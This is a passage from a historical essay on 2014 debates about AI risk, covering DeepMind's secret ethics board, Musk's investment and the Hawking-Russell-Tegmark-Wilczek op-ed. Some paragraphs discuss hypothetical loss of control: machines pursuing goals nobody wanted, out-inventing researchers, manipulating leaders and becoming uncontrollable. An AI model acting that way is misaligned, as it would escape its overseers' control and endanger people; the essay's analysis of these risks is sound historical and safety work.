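Much of the coverage confused misuse with loss of control, which need different remedies. Misuse occurs when an operator uses the machine to do harm, such as tracking everybody who walks past a camera, while loss of control occurs when the machine pursues something that nobody wanted, as Dewey's Oracle did. A committee that reviews proposed uses can catch a good deal of misuse, but it would be too late to stop the Busy Child, which became dangerous in the laboratory before anyone had put it to use. To prevent a case like that, a board would have to follow the research as it happened and have the power to stop it.

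The promise that the technology "isn't abused" suggests a concern about misuse, as did most of what people said about the board that winter. *As artificial intelligence grows, so do ethical concerns* (2014), an article on the news site SFGate, covered subjects such as drones that make the decision to kill. A blogger who had feared the article would be about an AI revolt, a danger the blogger thought largely imaginary, was pleasantly surprised and recommended it.

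Even the people best known for worrying about loss of control talked about misuse. Bosker printed five policies that Barrat, with advice from AI researchers, wanted the board to adopt. Three of them appear in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*: rules on when a system may physically harm people, limits on psychological manipulation, and measures against the concentration of excessive power. All three could guard against misuse of a machine that did exactly what its owner asked.

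Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), who had compared humans with chimpanzees in "Omens", welcomed the board on BBC radio. In the report on the Oxford Martin School's site, he warned of autonomous drones, mass surveillance by face recognition, and unemployment in logistics, administration and insurance underwriting. He called these short-term risks, which implies that he had longer-term ones in mind, but the reporter mentioned none. FHI also highlighted jobs and surveillance in its own notice of the interview. Perhaps Armstrong thought that people listening at breakfast would follow a point about insurance jobs more easily than one about machines destroying the planet. The drawback was that a national audience heard mostly about jobs from one of the few full-time researchers on AI risk.

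People discussing the board easily talked past each other. One machine-learning researcher told Re/code that the board smacked of self-aggrandisement and that the field was "a hell of a long way" from needing to worry about ethics. A LessWrong user objected that AI already flew planes and piloted drones armed with missiles. Both could be right if the researcher was thinking of AGI.

### What an ethics board could do

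Two ethicists, Patrick Lin and Evan Selinger, wrote the most careful discussion in a *Forbes* article, which Low (2014) reprinted in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*. When Muehlhauser told MIRI's supporters about the "rumored" board, he called the article the best coverage he had seen. He added that Legg was far from the only safety-conscious person at DeepMind.

Lin and Selinger noted that companies usually take ethics to mean obeying the law. Hardly any law dealt directly with AI research, so a board of compliance lawyers would have had little to do. It would also have had a reason to avoid investigating possible harms, because the company could then no longer plausibly say it didn't know about them. Lin and Selinger took DeepMind's demand as a hint that the founders wanted something broader than legal compliance.

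Lin and Selinger then compared a board inside the company with one outside it. Insiders can see confidential work and management listens to them, and hospitals had relied on internal ethics committees for thirty years. Outsiders can speak more freely because they don't risk their jobs. The case for insiders looks stronger for loss of control than Lin and Selinger made it, because an outsider who cannot see the research will not notice a dangerous experiment, although insiders are also the people who most want the experiment to succeed.

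Their last worry was that Google had agreed to the board only to please the sellers. Reports that DeepMind had "insisted" on it implied that Google was reluctant, and a reluctant owner might keep the board for show. Still, they found the news encouraging, whether the board would deal with privacy or existential risk.

Lin expected the board to have little power. Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* quotes his comment to Re/code that it should merely raise issues software designers might not consider. A LessWrong user asked Legg for a second interview, but learned that DeepMind was not talking to the media and posted the unanswered questions. One was whether DeepMind could take back its intellectual property if Google ignored the board. Another user doubted that any contract would hold up against Google's lawyers, and thought the board's best chance was to get one of Google's founders interested.

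### The negotiations

Five years later, Hodson reported on a contract that addressed the question about intellectual property. DeepMind and Google had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior barristers in London, in the year before the sale. According to a person familiar with the deal, it put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, under the board's control, which prevented Google from taking it over unilaterally. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. Such a board would be very different from Lin's advisers, but it would also be far from an independent check if the people building the technology held three of the seats.

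Mallaby's book has the fullest account of the bargaining. The founders demanded a ban on military uses of their technology as well as an ethics board. They had leverage because Facebook was also bidding, and Hodson adds that DeepMind still had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by making games. Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, objected that the structure reduced Google's control. That was its purpose, but the objection was understandable from a company about to spend $650 million.

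Suleyman was the founder who pressed Google hardest for the board, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which describes most of the book as carefully researched. But Mallaby's account of the talks rests largely on participants' memories, and those who insisted on safety in 2013 have more reason to remember it than those who haggled over it. Hodson's reporting supports the claim that there was a formal agreement, but most of his 25 sources were anonymous, and DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions about it.

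If the contract was as Hodson describes, its weak point was the term AGI. The board would have nothing to take control of until somebody built AGI, and someone would then have to decide that a given program qualified. Meanwhile, DeepMind would depend on Google's money. In 2017 it lost £282 million, and it spent £200 million on staff alone. The founders had the most leverage before they signed, when they could still have gone to Facebook or stayed independent. Afterwards, apart from the contract, their leverage came mainly from the loyalty of researchers who might leave with them and the good publicity that DeepMind brought to Google.

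### What became of the board and the military ban

The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and reached no conclusions. In 2016 Hassabis described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople and said their names would probably be public "shortly". *The Guardian* reported in 2017 that DeepMind still refused to say who the members were, what they discussed or whether they had officially met. The newspaper had asked repeatedly since the sale and received one on-the-record answer.

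In October 2017 DeepMind launched a separate research group on the effects of AI on society, including biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, and the group promised to publish all its work. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reports that Suleyman said at the time that the secret board dealt with the ethics of AGI, which he thought was 10 to 30 years away. Those who had guessed in 2014 that the board was about privacy were therefore probably wrong. Without minutes or members' names, outsiders could not tell whether the board was doing its job or hardly met.

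DeepMind's health division had a more open panel, whose history gives some idea of what such bodies could do. Suleyman set it up in 2016 to review work with British hospitals, and he promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in late 2017. According to people familiar with the event, he was concerned that the panel was window-dressing, and Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, defended the panel as unusually free to speak in public. In November 2018 Google absorbed the division, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent.

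The founders also negotiated with Google for a legal structure that would make the whole of DeepMind more independent. The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its main AI research team.

The military ban is harder to trace because nobody seems to have published its wording. Google made a broader promise in 2018, when its new AI principles ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both commitments in February 2025, in an announcement Hassabis co-wrote. This did not by itself cancel a private agreement from 2014. But after the merger it would have been difficult to tell which of Google's AI systems counted as DeepMind's technology, so a ban covering only that technology would have meant little even if it was still in force. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the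 Military*, recalls Hassabis still urging caution in November 2022, a little over two years before Google dropped the pledge, when he advised against "moving fast and breaking things".

### Musk's reasons for investing

Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. *The New York Times* reported in 2023, according to Benzinga, that he did so after a 2012 conversation with Hassabis. Musk wanted to settle people on Mars, and Hassabis told him that the plan would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. Musk was speechless. He later tried to buy DeepMind himself but lost it to Google.

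The public first heard much about Elon Musk's motives on 17 June 2014, when he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, without seeking a return. *Elon Musk* (Weiss, 2014) quotes him as saying, "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on." When an interviewer suggested escaping to Mars, he replied that the AI would "chase us there pretty quickly". Hassabis had made the same point two years earlier, though viewers could not have known that. The answer delighted the LessWrong user who posted *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*.

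A small shareholder may learn more than the public about what a company is building, but has little say in it. By the time Musk spoke, Google owned DeepMind, so he no longer had even a shareholder's access to information about its work.

He also brought up *Terminator* with the interviewers, a comparison that Barrat had called a fallacy. "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator," he said, according to Fortune (2017), adding that people should try to make sure the outcomes were good. His fear of a *Terminator*-like catastrophe was the subject of Weiss's headline. One LessWrong commenter didn't mind the comparison, arguing that it is often easier to lead people to an idea from something they already know, even if it is inaccurate.

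## The op-ed by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (April and May 2014)

In April 2014, three months after Google bought DeepMind, Stephen Hawking, then the world's best-known living physicist, published a warning about AI with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The article first appeared in *The Huffington Post* on the weekend of 19 April, and a blog copy from 22 April preserves its original title, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). People usually date it to 1 May, when the British newspaper *The Independent* ran it.

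They timed the article to the opening of *Transcendence*, Wally Pfister's film about an AI researcher, played by Johnny Depp, whose colleagues copy his mind into a computer as he dies. The copy soon becomes powerful enough to frighten them. They wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction was tempting but might be humanity's worst mistake. They called the film a blockbuster, but it did poorly in cinemas. Seth Baum, who had also reviewed Barrat's book, took the film more seriously than most, and in *Film Review* (Baum 2014) he wrote that it raised deep and timely questions, including whether anyone should create such a mind.

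### Two printings and an earlier text

The two versions make the same case in nearly the same words. The later one, in *The Independent*, changes the aliens' "text message" to a "message" and drops the word "small" from its description of the institutes that study AI risk. It also cuts the point in the last sentence that the subject concerns more than "scientists, industrialists and generals", and corrects the name of CSER.

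The headline changed much more. The Independent used *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with Hawking's name in front and the words in quotation marks as if he had said them, although they appear nowhere in the article. The line below does credit "a group of leading scientists".

Tegmark seems to have done most of the organising. *COSMIC QUEST*, an interview with him in The Humanist, says he "rallied" Hawking and the others. He also supplied much of the text. His article "Humanity in Jeopardy", published in *The Huffington Post* in January 2014, already argues that no physical law rules out computers better than brains. An even earlier version appears in *Life As We Know It*, his answer to Edge's 2013 question about what people should worry about. In it, he imagines a technology "outsmarting all financial markets" and manipulating human leaders, a list that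 the op-ed repeats almost unchanged.

More importantly, the op-ed mentions neither the experts who doubted superhuman AI would come soon nor any forecast of when it might arrive. In 2013 Tegmark had told readers that many experts held such doubts, while others, such as Kurzweil, expected it by 2030. Tegmark had also thought it "quite clear" that the effects of superhuman AI would be explosive, whereas the op-ed says only that an explosive transition is possible.

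The op-ed also left out Tegmark's one concrete proposal. He had argued that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity in our lifetime, people should spend at least 1% of GDP on studying it and deciding what to do. For the United States alone, that would have been about $170 billion a year. A 1% chance doesn't by itself justify spending 1% of GDP, because the right amount depends on how much each dollar would reduce the danger. Nobody knew how much it would in 2013, and the few dozen researchers then working on the problem could hardly have spent $170 billion.

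The op-ed's most quoted sentence calls success in creating AI "the biggest event in human history". The sentence is not in Tegmark's earlier texts and was probably Russell's, since he later used the phrase as the title of his first BBC Reith Lecture (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell*, 2021).

In MIRI's *Max Tegmark on the mathematical universe*, an interview about his new book, Tegmark said people had learned to fear nuclear weapons through films such as *The Day After*. He thought a horror film "less unrealistic than Terminator III" could teach them a rational fear of unfriendly AI if groups like MIRI backed it up with arguments. But *The Day After* came out in 1983, 38 years after Hiroshima, when people already knew that nuclear weapons worked. A film about AI would have to make people afraid of a machine that nobody had built. *Transcendence* was a poor candidate because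 its dangerous machine is a copy of a human.

He also told MIRI that more opinion leaders should understand existential risks. Recruiting Hawking fits that plan well.

All four authors had ties to institutes they praised, and neither newspaper mentioned this. They named four places as doing serious research on the risks: CSER, FHI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new group in the Boston area that Tegmark had helped to found. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) says that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on CSER's advisory board, and CSER itself called them its advisors. Wilczek was on FLI's board. FLI hadn't held its launch yet, so its research record was necessarily thin.

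### From Siri to the aliens

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek begin with recent progress: self-driving cars, the computer that won at *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They predict that the coming decades will bring much larger advances. The prediction was right, but the examples were weak evidence for it because each system did only one kind of job. They don't mention deep learning or DeepMind's Atari player, which would have been better signs of where the field was going.

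They write that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so tools that magnify it might help to end war, disease and poverty. But they warn that success in creating AI might also be the last event in human history, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Like Barrat, they make the catastrophe conditional on people failing to prepare.

In the near term, Hawking and his co-authors write, armies might use weapons that choose and kill their own targets. They say that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty against such weapons. Human Rights Watch had, but on the UN side one independent expert, Christof Heyns, had called for a moratorium. In September 2026, at a New York forum that FLI co-sponsored, ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating a treaty. In the medium term, Hawking and his co-authors expect AI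 to bring both great wealth and great dislocation, a point they take from *The Second Machine Age*, a book on the economics of automation by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee.

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek write that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Much of the reporting on DeepMind's ethics board had confused these two problems.

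They argue that superintelligence is possible because brains are arrangements of particles and no physical law prevents other arrangements from computing better. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nothing can be more intelligent than a human. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and engineers face neither limit. But the argument shows only that such a machine could exist, not that people can work out how to build one. Commercial fusion power is also physically possible, but engineers had been pursuing it since the 1950s and had not yet achieved it.

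Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek are physicists, so their authority should count most on this step. They would be good people to ask whether some law of nature rules out better computers than brains. Their training is much less relevant to how soon anyone could build such a machine, or whether its makers could control it.

Russell's name carries more weight on those questions, and he had been thinking about them for a long time. Chace notes in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk* that the last chapter of the 1994 textbook asked "What if we succeed?" and that Russell warned against naive predictions from Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. But Russell was only one expert, and the textbook's other author, Peter Norvig of Google, did not sign. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors put the chance of catastrophe at 8% on average, which is frightening but also means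 that most of them did not expect one.

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek rely on Good's intelligence explosion to get from a superhuman machine to an uncontrollable one. They then imagine such machines out-inventing researchers and developing weapons that people can't understand. These are all things the machines could do, but the op-ed gives no reason why a machine would do them against its makers' wishes. Dewey's example of the button and Omohundro's of the chess robot were meant to supply that reason. A reader who knew neither example could finish the op-ed believing that intelligence by itself makes a machine dangerous.

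Near the end, the op-ed compares the arrival of advanced AI to the arrival of aliens. If a superior civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would hardly reply, "OK, call us when you get here", and leave the lights on for them. Yet Hawking and his co-authors write that this is more or less what is happening with AI.

The op-ed's only date for superintelligence comes from an analogy in which aliens send word that they will arrive in "a few decades". The analogy also treats their arrival as certain, while the op-ed argues only that superintelligence is possible and that an intelligence explosion might follow.

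Müller and Bostrom's survey allows a rough correction to the alien message. The median estimates from the most-cited authors were a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Multiplying these medians, which is a crude method, gives at least a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2080. An accurate message in 2014 would therefore have been, "There is at least one chance in four that we'll arrive within 66 years." Most governments would still want to prepare for that, so the comparison still holds, but it supports much less urgency than the original message does.

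The comparison also fails because aliens would come whatever people did, while AI arrives only if somebody builds it. People have more power over the outcome with AI, since they can choose its design or decide not to build it. On the other hand, aliens would already exist, and people could send them questions. Legg had pointed out that it is hard to do safety research on a machine whose design nobody knows.

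The op-ed ends by complaining that little serious research deals with "these issues" outside a few non-profit institutes. This was roughly true of loss of control, but not of the other harms the op-ed lists. Economists had been studying automation and jobs for decades, and the op-ed cites a book on the subject.

### Hawking's warning

The article drew little attention at first. James Hamblin wrote in *The Atlantic* that the first printing had gone largely unnoticed. After the second, Symons wrote in *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?*, on the bioethics site BioEdge, that the article had received only modest attention despite running in two major publications. He quoted Hamblin, who already had "a hundred thousand things" to be concerned about and wondered whether he really needed to add a singularity. This evidence is thin, because neither writer gave readership figures and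 Symons relied partly on Hamblin, though neither had an obvious reason to play the article down.

Many who noticed the op-ed treated it as Hawking's alone. Symons wrote that "Hawking claims" AI is a grave risk and never named the other three. One blog headed its report *Stephen Hawking Warns Of Possible Dire Threat To Mankind* (2014), though it listed all four authors underneath. Another blogger reposted HuffPost's text as *BEWARE OF SUPER MACHINES* (2014) and credited "Steven Hawking" in the headline. But Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* names all four, and MIT News credited Tegmark, an MIT professor. MIT News also said the four wanted more money spent on studying "the robotic revolution", although the op-ed mentions neither robots nor research budgets.

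Hawking's fame probably got the article into a second newspaper, but it also drew attention away from the only author who worked on AI. Readers who saw only the headlines could fairly ask what a cosmologist knew about the subject. The film caused a similar problem, because it gave readers a reason to think of science fiction even though the authors had asked them not to. The writer for Electronic Design, who admitted he hadn't seen the film, quoted a critic who placed it in the same technophobic tradition as *2001*.

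Leading AI researchers don't seem to have published replies that spring. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, came closest in a Reddit question-and-answer session in May. According to FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he told readers not to be fooled by people who claimed to have a solution to AGI, and called Vicarious, one of the companies Musk had invested in, mostly hype. He wasn't answering the op-ed, but his remarks are relevant to its opening claim of rapid progress, because some of what looked like progress to outsiders was marketing. They aren't relevant to what would happen if someone did build AGI.

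### Newspaper coverage and opinion polls

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied newspaper coverage of AI over a much longer period. They searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate its optimism on a five-point scale and mark any hopes and fears it expressed from a list.

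Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the 30 years. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most closely tied to AI between 2010 and 2015.

The tripling was less dramatic than it sounds, because Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, fewer than eight a year in a newspaper that publishes tens of thousands of articles. They also counted a fear as present if at least one of the three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. If loss of control had the same error rate, the real total would be closer to 187.

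The study also can't show whether Hawking and his co-authors changed anything, because the rise began more than four years before their article and the figures are yearly. The researchers used the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion, which is imperfect because its readers didn't write it. As a check, they ran a similar count on Reddit comments and found that mentions of loss of control were becoming more common there too. This supports the newspaper results a little, though people who discuss AI on Reddit are hardly typical of the public either.

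The Pew Research Center published a more direct measure of public opinion, the poll *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future*, on 17 April 2014, just before the film opened. Its interviewers had telephoned 1,001 American adults in February, two months before the op-ed. Of these, 59% expected technology to make people's lives mostly better in the long run, and 30% expected it to make them mostly worse. About half thought that within 50 years computers would make art as well as people do.

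The complete list of questions in Pew Research Center's *Survey Questions* (2014) includes nothing about superhuman machines or losing control of them. The nearest questions concern robot carers for the old and sick, which 65% thought would be a change for the worse, and driverless cars, which 48% would ride in. The 59% is therefore not evidence that Americans were relaxed about AI risk. Respondents were cheerful about technology in general but disliked all four of the specific changes that Pew described, including drones and genetically altered babies, and they might well have disliked superhuman machines too if Pew had asked.

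In a 2015 British Science Association poll, which Fast and Horvitz cite, one in three people thought the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. Without an earlier poll on the same question, nobody can tell how many of them had thought so before Hawking spoke out.

### The MIT panel and *Superintelligence*

FLI held its public launch at MIT on 24 May 2014. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) describes a discussion of what people could do to gain the benefits of new technology and avoid the risks, and the op-ed ends in almost the same words. The actor Alan Alda moderated. Two of the five speakers were geneticists, George Church on synthetic biology and Ting Wu on personal genetics.

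The other three divided up AI much as the op-ed had. Wilczek covered near-term AI and autonomous weapons, McAfee the economic gains and the inequality that might come with them, and CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn the long-term scenarios, including the singularity. Tallinn, the only panelist to speak on superintelligence, was a software engineer and philanthropist, and nobody on stage did AI research for a living. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Alda, Church, Tallinn and Wilczek were all on FLI's board, and the event was more a launch for FLI than a debate.

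Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July. In August Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes", which brought the book to far more people than a work of philosophy usually reaches. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, reports that Bill Gates and the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit also took the book seriously, while the doubters tended to work in AI.

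Hawking returned to the subject in December 2014, and this time the press paid attention. In a BBC interview that was partly about his new speech software, he said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as quoted in Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?* (2016). The remark was shorter and blunter than the op-ed, and the quoted sentence left out the op-ed's "unless" clause. The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* credits him with reviving the debate.

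It also drew a kind of reply that the op-ed had not. Mark Bishop, an AI researcher at Goldsmiths in London, answered with *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. He thought Hawking was partly right, in that machines would never enslave people but might do harm if people gave them jobs they were too stupid to do.
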